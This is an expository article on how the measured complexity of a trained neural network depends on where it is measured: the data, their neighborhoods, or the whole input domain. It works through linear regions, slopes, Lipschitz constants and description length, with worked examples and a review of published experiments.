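# Measuring the Complexity of a Learned Function on Its Data Distribution and Across Its Whole Input Domain

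## Learned functions, input domains and measures of complexity

The complexity of a learned function is how intricate a rule a neural network applies to its inputs after training. Researchers measure it by how fast the output changes as the input moves, how many flat pieces make up the function, or how short a description of its outputs can be. Much of the interest in complexity comes from a puzzle about large networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis recount in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that these networks have enough parameters to memorize images with randomly shuffled labels. Yet when trained on the correct labels, they usually do well on new images. A popular explanation is that, of all the functions that fit the data, networks tend to learn simple ones.

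Testing that explanation requires choosing the inputs at which to measure complexity. A classifier for 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits classifies any grid of 784 brightness values, and nearly all such grids look like television static. The classifier may follow a simple rule on digits and a complicated one on static, or the reverse.

### Networks, data and error

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. One of the most popular is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network arranges neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, treat the network as a single function from lists of d numbers to lists of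 k numbers. A network's input domain is the set of all inputs for which it is defined. The formula is defined on all of d-dimensional space, but the data format often restricts the domain, for instance to brightness values between 0 and 1. Some domains are finite, such as the 128 possible inputs to a network that takes seven bits.

Training starts from a sample of inputs with their correct outputs. A loss function scores each prediction, and an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to lower the average loss on the sample. That average is the training error. What users care about is the error on new inputs, and to say anything about those, theory assumes a data distribution: a probability distribution from which the training examples and all ordinary test examples come independently. The expected loss on a fresh draw is the risk, and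 the test error on held-out examples estimates it. (Terminology varies here. Petersen and Zech speak of a small "generalization error" when the risk barely exceeds the training error, while other authors use the phrase for the test error itself.)

The support of the data distribution is the part of the input domain where the distribution puts probability. Because the risk is an average over the data distribution, the network's behavior outside the support cannot affect it. For example, changing a digit classifier's answers on images of static would leave its risk on digits unchanged. In practice, however, a trace of sensor noise that can take any value spreads the support over the entire domain, so the regions differ only in whether they carry appreciable probability or almost none.

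In-distribution generalization means accuracy on new inputs from the data distribution. Out-of-distribution behavior is what the network does on inputs from a different distribution. That distribution may cover parts of the domain that the training data never reached, or it may differ only in how probable each input is.

A function that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolant, and there are usually a great many of them. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) train networks that take seven bits and return one, using 64 of the 128 possible inputs. Each of the other 64 inputs can have either output, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, fit the training set perfectly. The restriction of a function is that function considered only on a chosen subset of its inputs. All these interpolants have the same restriction to the training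 inputs, and each is a different extension of it to the whole domain. A learner that picked an extension uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the remaining 64 inputs, so any success beyond chance must come from a preference among interpolants that the training examples do not supply. Such a preference is called an inductive bias.

### Linear regions, slopes and the Lipschitz constant

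The geometry of ReLU networks makes their complexity fairly concrete. Each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its weighted sum. As long as no neuron switches, the network computes an affine function, which is a constant plus fixed multiples of the inputs. The whole function is therefore piecewise affine, made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

Two neurons are enough to show this. Petersen and Zech use the function

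h(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2).

For x below 0, both neurons are off and h(x) = 0. Between 0 and ½, only the first is on, and h(x) = 2x. Above ½, both are on, and h(x) = 2x − (4x − 2) = 2 − 2x. On the interval from 0 to 1, the graph is a hat with two pieces, one rising to 1 and the other falling back to 0. Outside that interval, the second piece keeps falling to the right of 1, and there is a third, level piece to the left of 0.

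Such a piece is called a linear region. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), a study of how many regions networks use, gives a typical definition of a region as a maximal connected set with nonempty interior on which the network is affine. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six conflicting definitions in the literature. Some authors count the combinations of neurons that can be on together, while others count only the affine pieces of the resulting function. These counts can differ because two combinations may produce the same piece. For one network with two inputs and six hidden neurons, the count ranges from three to seven depending on the definition.

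The number of regions an architecture could produce is also a poor guide to how many a given network has. Composing n copies of the hat function gives a sawtooth with 2ⁿ linear pieces between 0 and 1, from a network with only two neurons per layer. Networks with random weights have far fewer regions than such constructions. Petersen and Zech show one with 20 hidden neurons in two layers that has 114 regions, and another with 25 hidden neurons in five layers that has 110. Classical learning theory deals with the richness of the whole class of functions an architecture can express, whereas the complexity of a learned function is a property of one member of that class.

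Counting regions over the whole domain is rarely feasible. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, exact counting is intractable even for networks with one hidden layer, and that with two or more hidden layers it is already hard to decide whether there is more than one region. Researchers therefore count along line segments or in small patches, and must choose where to place them. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, replace the count with the average density of creases under the data distribution, because this is "where model complexity is most relevant". That may be right, but it is a substantive claim about networks that needs its own evidence.

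Region counts ignore how steep the pieces are. For that there is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and its size, the Jacobian norm. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and average it over test points. It has a direct reading. If small independent noise of variance ε disturbs each input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is approximately ε times the squared norm. (They apply it to the class probabilities that the network assigns. Other studies use the raw outputs, whose Jacobian is constant within each linear region.)

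The Lipschitz constant of a function over a set of inputs is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the set. It is a worst-case measure, whereas the Jacobian norm at a point is local. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses the fact that this constant equals the largest Jacobian norm on the set, if the norm is the spectral norm, which is the greatest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector. The equality requires a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. For example, if a function is constant on each of two separate clusters of data but takes a different value on each, its Jacobian norm is zero at every data point, while the ratio between points in different clusters is greater than zero.

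Each of these quantities needs a measurement region, the set or distribution of inputs at which one evaluates it. The hat function shows how the values move:

| Measurement region | Affine pieces | Average steepness | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to ½ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 to 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Widening the interval never lowers the Lipschitz constant, because a maximum over a larger set is at least as large. The average slope can fall, and here it halves when the interval grows to include the flat stretch. Comparing a function on its data distribution with the same function across its whole input domain can therefore give different results depending on whether we take the maximum or the average of the slopes.

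Studies of neural networks often measure complexity over one of three kinds of region. On-data complexity is measured at training or test inputs, or averaged over the data distribution. Near-data complexity is measured in small neighborhoods around data points. Whole-domain complexity is measured over all inputs, or over inputs spread evenly through the domain.

### Description length and simplicity bias

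Another family of measures is based on how much information it takes to write a function down. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. It is low for a thousand alternating zeros and ones and almost certainly high for the results of a thousand coin flips. No program can compute it for every string, so researchers use measures based on compression instead, usually Lempel-Ziv complexity. The algorithm behind this measure scans a string and adds each new phrase to a dictionary, which stays small if the string is repetitive.

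Applying this to a network requires turning its function into a string. Valle Pérez and colleagues list all 128 inputs of a seven-bit network in numerical order and record the output for each. Their score is the number of dictionary phrases, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times log₂ 128, which is 7. A function with the same output everywhere gets the minimum score of 7. Listing the inputs in another order would give another string, but they expect the effect to be negligible for any order that is itself simple. The measure requires a finite list of inputs, so for networks that take images, someone has to choose which images to list.

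Simplicity bias is the tendency of an architecture or a training method to favor functions of low complexity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, call it well documented, but the phrase covers at least two claims. One concerns networks before training. Choose all the weights at random, and ask for the probability P(f) that the network computes a particular function f. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue from algorithmic information theory that it should obey

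P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate description length of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. A function that takes more bits to describe has an exponentially lower ceiling on its probability. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) finds the same theme across recent work; in the summary that *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* gives, the usual ways of setting up a network produce a distribution over functions that leans sharply toward simple ones.

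The other claim is that, during training, networks fit their data with simple functions even when complex ones would fit equally well. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) use the term "simplicity bias" in this sense in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They attribute the tendency to the architecture, especially the activation function, and add that gradient descent can reinforce it.

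The formula for P(f) limits the probability of each single function, so it does not by itself determine how complex a typical random network's function is. There are far more complex functions than simple ones, because roughly 2ᴷ strings have complexity K. If the probability of an individual function halves with every extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. If the probability falls more slowly, most random networks compute complex functions, even though each simple function is more probable than each complex one. Mingard and colleagues observed both situations in networks that differed only in the spread of their initial weights.

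The word "function" is also ambiguous. When Mingard and colleagues discuss classifiers of ordinary data, they identify a function with the labels it gives to the training and test inputs, so two networks that agree on those inputs count as the same function however much they disagree elsewhere. In the seven-bit experiments, a function means the outputs on the entire domain. Chang and colleagues note that earlier studies of sensitivity used evenly spaced inputs in one case and straight paths between inputs in another. A bias toward simplicity on one of these sets does not imply a bias on the others, because a function that is simple on some inputs can be arbitrarily complex on the full domain. A claim that neural networks prefer simple functions therefore needs to specify the inputs.

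### An example and two questions

Novak and colleagues use two functions, x³ sin x and x, to show that complexity depends on the input domain. Over the whole real line, x³ sin x is more complex. It oscillates with ever larger swings and has no finite Lipschitz constant, whereas x is a straight line of slope 1. Between −0.01 and 0.01, however, x³ sin x is close to x⁴ and never exceeds 10⁻⁸, so for most purposes it is the constant 0. Its slope there stays below about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the line is more complex if complexity is measured by steepness. A short calculation shows that this remains true for intervals that extend up to about 0.65 on either side of zero.

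Novak and colleagues reported that the complexity of trained networks, like that of x³ sin x, depends on where it is measured, with networks markedly less sensitive around their training data than far from it. It remains to ask how much the measurement region changes the result, for which measures, and in which direction.

The second question is which region's complexity predicts which kind of performance. Complexity over the whole domain might help predict error on new data from the same distribution, even though the definition of risk excludes everything outside the support. A finite training set leaves most of the support unvisited, and a network's bias toward simple functions over the whole domain might determine its outputs there. Complexity measured at the data may not predict performance on inputs unlike the training data, because it need not constrain what the network does far from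 the data.

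## How the choice of inputs changes the complexity of one function

Now that the formulas include the measurement region, we can calculate by hand how much a complexity score depends on that region, at least for simple functions.

### Averages, maxima and tables

An average needs a probability distribution μ over inputs. The mean squared gradient norm of a function f is

G(f, μ) = ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖² dμ(x),

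where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at x. For a function of one variable with one output, this is the mean squared slope. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, call the quantity geometric complexity. They take μ to be the data distribution and estimate the integral by averaging over the training set. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) allows μ to be any probability distribution. An older relative, the Dirichlet energy, integrates the squared gradient over a fixed part of space in which every portion counts equally.

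In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is a constant matrix Jᵢ on each linear region, so the integral becomes a weighted sum, Σ pᵢ‖Jᵢ‖², where pᵢ is the probability of region i under μ. Changing the measurement region changes only the weights. A linear region that contains no data has zero weight in the on-data average, however steep the function is there. An affine function has the same Jacobian everywhere, so it gets the same score on any measurement region, as Dherin and colleagues point out.

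A complexity measure defined as a maximum, or more exactly a supremum (the least upper bound), depends on which inputs are in the set but not on how probable they are. The Lipschitz constant is one such measure.

Description length needs a finite list of inputs, S. The Kolmogorov complexity of the table of outputs on that list is K(f on S).

### Five regions of input space

Some purposes need a finer division than on-data, near-data and whole-domain complexity. Images of handwritten digits illustrate five regions worth distinguishing.

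- The training points are a finite set of images, 60,000 of them in the widely used MNIST collection.
- Their neighborhoods contain every image within some small distance of a training image. The experimenter has to choose the distance.
- The support also contains the digits that people could have written but did not.
- The gaps between data points contain mixtures, such as a 3 half faded into an 8. Few of them look like anything a person would write.
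- The rest of the domain is nearly all static.

The regions overlap. When the data fill an interval on a line, the gaps between training points are part of the support, but a gap between two separate clusters lies outside it. A neighborhood can also extend outside the support, since adding a little noise to every pixel of a scanned digit may produce an image that no scanner would.

Each region of the input domain requires a different way of choosing inputs. Khromov and Singh study the gaps between data points by evaluating the Jacobian at random weighted averages of training and test inputs. Novak and colleagues choose inputs along closed loops. A loop through three training images crosses the gaps between them, while a randomly placed loop is extremely unlikely to come near real data.

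### Two functions that trade places

Let the data be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and let the domain run from −10 to 10. Function A is zero on the data interval and zigzags everywhere else, with a slope that alternates between 5 and −5. Function B has the same zigzag on the data interval and is zero everywhere else. Each tooth of the zigzag is 0.2 wide and rises from 0 to 0.5 before returning to 0.

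| Measure | A on the data | B on the data | A on the domain | B on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared slope | 0 | 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Lipschitz constant | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Affine pieces | 1 | 20 | 181 | 22 |

The data interval covers a tenth of the domain, so the mean squared slope over the whole domain is 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 for A and 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 for B. By this measure, B is simpler over the domain by a factor of nine, although A is simpler on the data. The ordering by number of affine pieces reverses in the same way. The Lipschitz constant is larger for B on the data but equal for the two functions over the domain.

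A regular zigzag has a short description no matter how many teeth it has, so the example has to be changed to work for description length. If a coin flip decides whether each tooth points up or down, the slopes are still 5 and −5, but a program that prints B must store ten coin flips, all for teeth inside the data interval, and a program that prints A must store ninety, all for teeth outside it. The ranking by description length then also reverses, with B more complex on the data interval and A more complex on the whole domain.

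No amount of data from this distribution would reveal the teeth of A. This matters when researchers estimate a whole-domain quantity from training points. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) defines the Dirichlet energy over a box and, because exact integration is intractable for a high-dimensional network, offers the average over training points as an empirical estimate. For A, that average is 0 however large the training set, while the average over the domain is 22.5. The training average estimates the integral weighted by the data distribution, which generally matches the average over the box only if the data are spread evenly over it. Random inputs drawn evenly from the box would estimate the box average without exact integration.

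### What a restriction fixes

As with the hat function, enlarging the measurement region cannot lower a supremum. Khromov and Singh use this to show that the largest Jacobian norm at the training points is at most the largest norm over the data distribution's support and its neighborhood, which is at most the largest norm over the whole domain.

An average can rise as well as fall, depending on the inputs added. If the data are uniform over a share w of the domain, then

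whole-domain average = w × (average on the data) + (1 − w) × (average elsewhere).

B has w = 0.1, and its average drops from 25 to 2.5 because the added stretch is flat. The formula also shows that the whole-domain average is at least w times the average on the data. It gives no upper bound, because the slope on the data doesn't limit the slope elsewhere. In high dimensions, w is usually so small that the lower bound is practically zero.

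A bound on the Lipschitz constant over the whole domain is much more informative. For a function with d inputs, k outputs and constant L, Dherin and colleagues show that the squared Frobenius norm is at most L² times the smaller of k and d, so any average of it is too. The converse fails. They warn that a function can have a low score at the data but a high Lipschitz constant because it is steep where there are no data, and A is an example of this.

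### The smoothest extension

Suppose that we know a function only on a subset S of the domain, where its Lipschitz constant is L. Every extension has a constant of at least L. The McShane–Whitney theorem guarantees that, for a function with real-number outputs, some extension has exactly L. The first of its two names refers to McShane's *Extension of range of functions* (1934). In the form that *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025) gives, the extension is

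F(x) = inf { f(y) + L·d(x, y) : y in S },

where d(x, y) is the distance between x and y, and inf is the greatest lower bound. The formula has a simple picture. Over each point y of S stands a cone whose tip is at height f(y) and whose sides rise with slope L, and F follows the lowest cone. At a point x of S, the cone with its tip there has height f(x). No other cone can be lower at x, because f would then have to change faster than L between the two tips. F therefore agrees with f on S. Moving a distance t changes the height of each cone by at most Lt, so it changes the height of the lowest cone by at most Lt too, and F has Lipschitz constant L.

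Downward cones give a second extension, the supremum of f(y) − L·d(x, y). This is the smallest extension with constant L, the upward cones give the largest, and any other lies between them. *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (von Luxburg and Bousquet, 2004) uses both for classifiers with labels 1 and −1. The sign of their midpoint gives each input the label of the nearest training example.

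How tightly L constrains an extension depends on the distance from the data. Suppose the data points are f(−1) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so that L = ½. Between them, the only possible extension is the straight line. At x = 10, an extension can take any value from −3.5 to 5.5. In general, two extensions with constant L differ by at most 2Lr at a distance r from the nearest data point.

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a similar assumption to derive upper and lower bounds on a function's values outside the support of the data. It assumes that the function's derivatives there stay within the range seen on the support, and the bounds are valid only if this is true. On the data, the slope of A is always 0, so the upper and lower bounds from first derivatives would both be exactly 0 everywhere.

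For networks with several outputs, one can extend each output separately, but the Lipschitz constant may then grow by a factor of up to the square root of the number of outputs. *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) notes that Kirszbraun's theorem avoids this increase when the inputs are points in Euclidean space.

These theorems prove that a smooth extension exists, but not that a learner will find it. Von Luxburg and Bousquet construct a small case in which a learner does not. Their function is a constant minus multiples of the distances to two of the training inputs. It fits the labels 1, 1, −1 and −1 on four training inputs, where its Lipschitz constant is 2, the lowest that those labels permit. At a fifth input, which is at distance 1 from an input where the value is 1, the function takes the value −3, so its Lipschitz constant over all five inputs is 4. Training a network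 raises the same issue. An ordinary loss function gives equal scores to the smoothest interpolant and the most jagged, so only an inductive bias can favor the smooth ones.

### Description length of a part and of the whole

For Kolmogorov complexity, the relation between a function and its restriction is

K(f on S) ≤ K(f) + K(S) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on f or S. To see why, take the shortest program for f and the shortest program that lists S, and add a few fixed instructions: list the inputs, apply f to each and print the results. *Complexity and Avoidance* (2022) states the general rule behind this, that a string computed from several others is at most as complex as all of them together, up to a constant. (The rule is for prefix complexity, the version in which each program marks its own end, so that a computer can read two programs one after the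 other.)

The term K(S) is necessary. Let f give the last binary digit of a whole number, and let S be a list of a thousand large numbers chosen at random. The table of outputs is a thousand random bits, and all of its complexity comes from S, since f is trivial. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) gives another example, a ripple pattern whose height is cos(r), where r is the distance from the center. Along a straight line that passes 20 units from the center, the height is cos(√(x² + 400)), where x is the distance along the line from the point nearest the center. This slice has a longer formula than the whole surface, and the extra number, 400, is the square of the line's distance from the center.

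If S is easy to describe, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 127, then K(S) is small and the restriction cannot be much more complex than the function. K(S) is much larger for natural data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. A complete list of their labels takes at most about 166,000 bits. The images take more than a billion bits before compression, and no known compression method would bring them close to the size of the labels. When K(S) is that large, the inequality does not rule out any labeling, even if the function is very simple.

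A function's complexity on S does not limit its complexity on the whole domain, because a function can be constant on S and as complicated as we like outside it. A simple extension always exists, since a program can store S and the table and output 0 everywhere else. But in the seven-bit experiments, more than 99.9% of the 2⁶⁴ interpolants need programs of at least 54 bits, because fewer than 2⁵⁴ programs are shorter than that.

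### "Uniform over the domain" is a choice

An average over the whole domain also depends on a choice of inputs, because someone has to decide where the domain ends. Suppose the domain in the zigzag example runs from −R to R. The mean squared slope is then 25(1 − 1/R) for A and 25/R for B, and the two are equal at R = 2. With R = 1.5, B is more complex, at 16.7 to A's 8.3. With R = 100, A is more complex, at 24.75 to B's 0.25. If a network's formula applies to all of d-dimensional space, the formula doesn't determine R, and no uniform distribution exists on an infinite space, so whoever measures the complexity has to choose a bounded domain.

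The averages also depend on the coordinate in which inputs are sampled. On the same domain, from −10 to 10, inputs can be chosen so that the fifth root of x, instead of x itself, is evenly spread. About 63% of the samples then fall in the data interval, compared with 10% before. The averages become 9.2 for A and 15.8 for B, so B again has the higher average. The fifth root is contrived, but image files commonly store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so images that are uniform in the stored values are not uniform in the amount of light.

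In high dimensions, the main difficulty is that uniform samples are almost all noise. If the data filled the middle tenth of each axis of a 784-dimensional box, they would occupy 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, and no feasible sample would include a point from that region. Ord similarly observes that almost all possible sequences of video frames turn into static immediately.

Uniform samples also don't represent the variety of the domain. The average brightness of a random 784-pixel image, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. MNIST digits, which are mostly black background, average about 0.13. A uniform sample will therefore contain no digits, dark images, bright images or large smooth shapes. An average over such a sample describes only how the network behaves on gray static.

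### Outside the convex hull

The words "near" and "far" need careful definition, as "uniform" does. One way to define them uses the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex set that contains every training input. In a plane, it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, say that a model interpolates at inputs inside the hull and extrapolates at inputs outside it. (Interpolation in this sense concerns where an input lies, not whether the function is an interpolant.) They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall inside the hull.

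To be inside the hull, an input must not extend beyond the training set in any direction. This condition is easy to meet for individual pixel values. If the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were independent, a new image would have about an 88% chance of having every value within the range found in the 50,000 training images. But the condition also applies to every weighted combination of pixel values, and a new image nearly always exceeds all the training images on at least one.

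The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite concerns points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the dimension d grows, a new point is almost sure to fall outside the sample's convex hull unless the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, or about 11 trillion for d = 100. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that the required sample also grows exponentially for other families of distributions.

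Even if natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, it may still take a very large training sample for new images to fall inside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the required sample still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the curve. When the data instead filled a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it made no difference. They also tested random selections of the 512 coordinates in a trained image classifier's internal representation. With 10 coordinates, 92% of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with 21% with 20 coordinates and none with 30.

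Test images come from the data distribution, and good classifiers label most of them correctly. An input can therefore lie outside the hull and still be in-distribution, so using the hull to detect out-of-distribution inputs can cause false alarms. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the hull as such a test but notes that in high dimensions the test flags most points in the space. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which is about where an optimizer should trust a learned model, notes that the hull may be too conservative and describes an enlarged version.

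Being outside the hull is also a poor indication of distance from the training data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10 at about 27% of the hull's diameter and describes the test images as not too far outside, though whether 27% is far depends on the purpose. Ord distinguishes leaving the hull from leaving the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, and calls the latter hyperpolation. For example, some border pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so brightening one of them by 1% takes an image out of that subspace, though no one could see the difference. Conversely, a half-and-half mixture of a 3 and an 8 from the training set is inside the hull by definition but may be far from any training image.

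Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but disputes the choice of coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the activity of their 128-neuron last hidden layer into a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In those coordinates, nearly all test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, about half were.

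Compression can produce this result artificially. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. The drawings misleadingly suggested interpolation, although no corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is harder to dismiss because it kept the information that the classifier needs. Even so, the share of test images inside the hull fell from nearly all to about half when the number of coordinates rose from 8 to 16, so hull membership depends heavily on how one represents the inputs.

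In the 16-number representation, some test images were inside the hull and others outside, so hull membership could also be compared directly with distance to the nearest training example. Distance predicted whether the classifier would be right much better than hull membership did, although for some ways of measuring distance this failed in the weakest CIFAR-10 networks. On this evidence, distance is the better definition of "near", but it still depends on the coordinates. Shifting a thin pen stroke sideways by two pixels changes many pixel values, yet a reader still sees the same digit. Distances inside a network's hidden layer depend on the function whose complexity is being measured, so which inputs count as near the data can differ between networks.

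The hull result also changes how to interpret complexity measured between data points. When inputs lie on a line, new data fall between the old, so these measurements cover the region where the function will be used. In pixel space, however, test images almost never fall within the region formed by mixtures of training images, and neither does random static. Complexity measured along those mixtures may still be informative about test images, but it is measured away from them.

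## Sensitivity and linear regions near and far from training data

In 2018, Novak and colleagues measured a trained network at its training images and at inputs that look nothing like them, a comparison that doesn't require a settled definition of distance from the data. They trained a ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 neurons on MNIST, repeated the training 128 times, and recorded how the network responded as they moved the input around closed loops.

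### The ellipse experiment

Novak and colleagues recorded the Jacobian norm of the class probabilities and the number of transitions, the points where a path crosses from one linear region into another. To count transitions, they used a code with a 1 for every neuron that is on at a given input and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The code changes whenever a neuron switches. They placed about a million evenly spaced points on each loop and added up the changes in the code between neighboring points.

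Each loop was an ellipse. Some were centered at the origin, with random axes, and were scaled so that their points had about the same norm as the training images. Others passed through three training images, either of different digits or of the same digit. Halfway between two of these images, the ellipse passes through an input equal to two thirds of their sum, minus one third of the other image.

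Both quantities dropped near the training images. Between the images, both were higher on loops through different digits than on loops through a single digit. Novak and colleagues suggested that this was because combinations of the same digit look more like real digits, which need not hold for more complex data. Both quantities stayed level along the random ellipses. The drop near training images seems to come from training. Novak and colleagues drew the creases of another network's last hidden layer on a flat slice through three training images, before and after training. After training, the images lay in areas with relatively few creases.

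The average over many random ellipses would be a level line for any network. If a and b are the random axes, the point at angle θ is a cos θ + b sin θ, and with Gaussian axes this point has the same distribution at every angle. Only the line's height relative to the dips on the fitted ellipses is therefore informative.

The Jacobian norm is also high between different digits partly because the network is accurate. If the network is nearly certain that one image is a 3 and the next is an 8, its vector of probabilities must move a distance of about √2 between them, so the average Jacobian norm along that arc is at least about √2 divided by the arc's length. This minimum does not apply between two 3s.

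### How much the softmax explains

A classifier turns its raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the raw outputs. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Even if a network's raw outputs were equally steep everywhere, its probabilities would be less sensitive at its training images, because it is most confident there.

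An appendix by Novak and colleagues makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. They assume that the raw outputs have similar slopes for all classes and at all inputs, and that the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. With n classes and probability p for the correct one, the Jacobian norm is then proportional to

(1 − p) √(n²p² + n − 2) / (n − 1).

For ten digits, this expression falls from 0.32 at p = 0.5 to 0.0012 at p = 0.999, a factor of more than 250. The formula matched the general pattern of the norms measured at 1,000 test images in a CIFAR-10 network. The softmax alone could therefore produce a deep dip. Novak and colleagues preferred the softmax version because it predicted test error better than the raw version, but their ellipse plots cannot show how much of the dip would remain without the softmax.

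The transition count depends only on the hidden neurons, so it avoids this problem, and its dip is better evidence that the network is simpler around its training images. But images of the same digit resemble one another, so an ellipse through them is shorter than one through different digits, and the count per step would be lower even if creases were equally dense everywhere. The difference in length does not explain the dips within a single ellipse.

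The networks also had no biases, so multiplying a normalized input by a positive constant never switches a neuron on or off, and every linear region is a cone with its tip at the origin. In this experiment, "far from the data" therefore means in a different direction from the data rather than simply larger.

### The contrast reverses during training

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the density of creases throughout training. They usually placed 50 points around an input at a distance of 0.005, one on each side along 25 random perpendicular directions. They ran these points through the network and counted the neurons that were on for some points and off for others, because each such neuron has a crease that cuts through the neighborhood. They called this count local complexity. It is approximate because every layer distorts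 the neighborhood, but in a small MNIST network it followed the same trend as exact region counts around 500 training images.

They compared training images, test images and random inputs drawn uniformly from the range of the data. Local complexity usually fell at first, rose until the network fit its training set, and then fell again. In fully connected MNIST networks, the rise was sharp at the training images but not at test images or random inputs. For part of training, creases were therefore denser around the training images than around the other inputs, the reverse of the pattern in the ellipse experiment. In the final phase, local complexity at the training images dropped below its value at test images. For a network with four layers of 200 neurons and 1,000 training images, this phase began after roughly 10,000 steps.

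An earlier study, *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), computed upper bounds on the number of regions around training, test and random points over 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. The bounds fell and then rose, but did not fall again. This pattern was clearer at training and test points than at random ones. If the later three-phase account also applies to that network, the experiment may have ended before the second fall.

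In the final phase, local complexity also fell at random inputs, so the creases had not just moved from the data into the rest of the domain. Exact maps of two-dimensional slices showed them gathering along the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. In one network, two patches at the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two patches of the same area away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018.

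This suggests that the extra transitions between different digits in the ellipse experiment could come from crossing a decision boundary rather than from distance to the data. A path between different digits has to cross a boundary, while a path between two images of the same digit may not. It also means that the density of creases varies widely away from the data, since the gaps between classes can have many creases while random static has few.

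Some of a network's simplicity at remote inputs arises without learning. When Humayun and colleagues moved the measurement point away from the origin in a network with random weights and biases, local complexity fell. The hat function illustrates why in one dimension. It has creases only at 0 and ½, so it is affine beyond them. A fair comparison of data with random inputs should therefore match their distances from the origin, as the random ellipses did on average.

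The results also depended on the type of network:

| Network | Data | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,000 MNIST images | Sharp rise at training images, then a fall |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Rise and fall, with training and test images nearly the same |
| ResNet18 without batch normalization | CIFAR-10 and Imagenette | Rise, then fall |
| ResNet18 with batch normalization | Full ImageNet | Continuing rise at test images |
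| 12-layer GPT | Shakespeare text | High near training points early, low there late |

Batch normalization centers and rescales each neuron's input using its mean and spread over a batch of training examples. Subtracting the mean moves the neuron's switching boundary toward the middle of the batch, although a learned shift can move it again. In a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across an image) trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalization raised local complexity and weakened its fall late in training. Batch normalization is common in image networks, so the late fall in local complexity around the data cannot be a general law of training.

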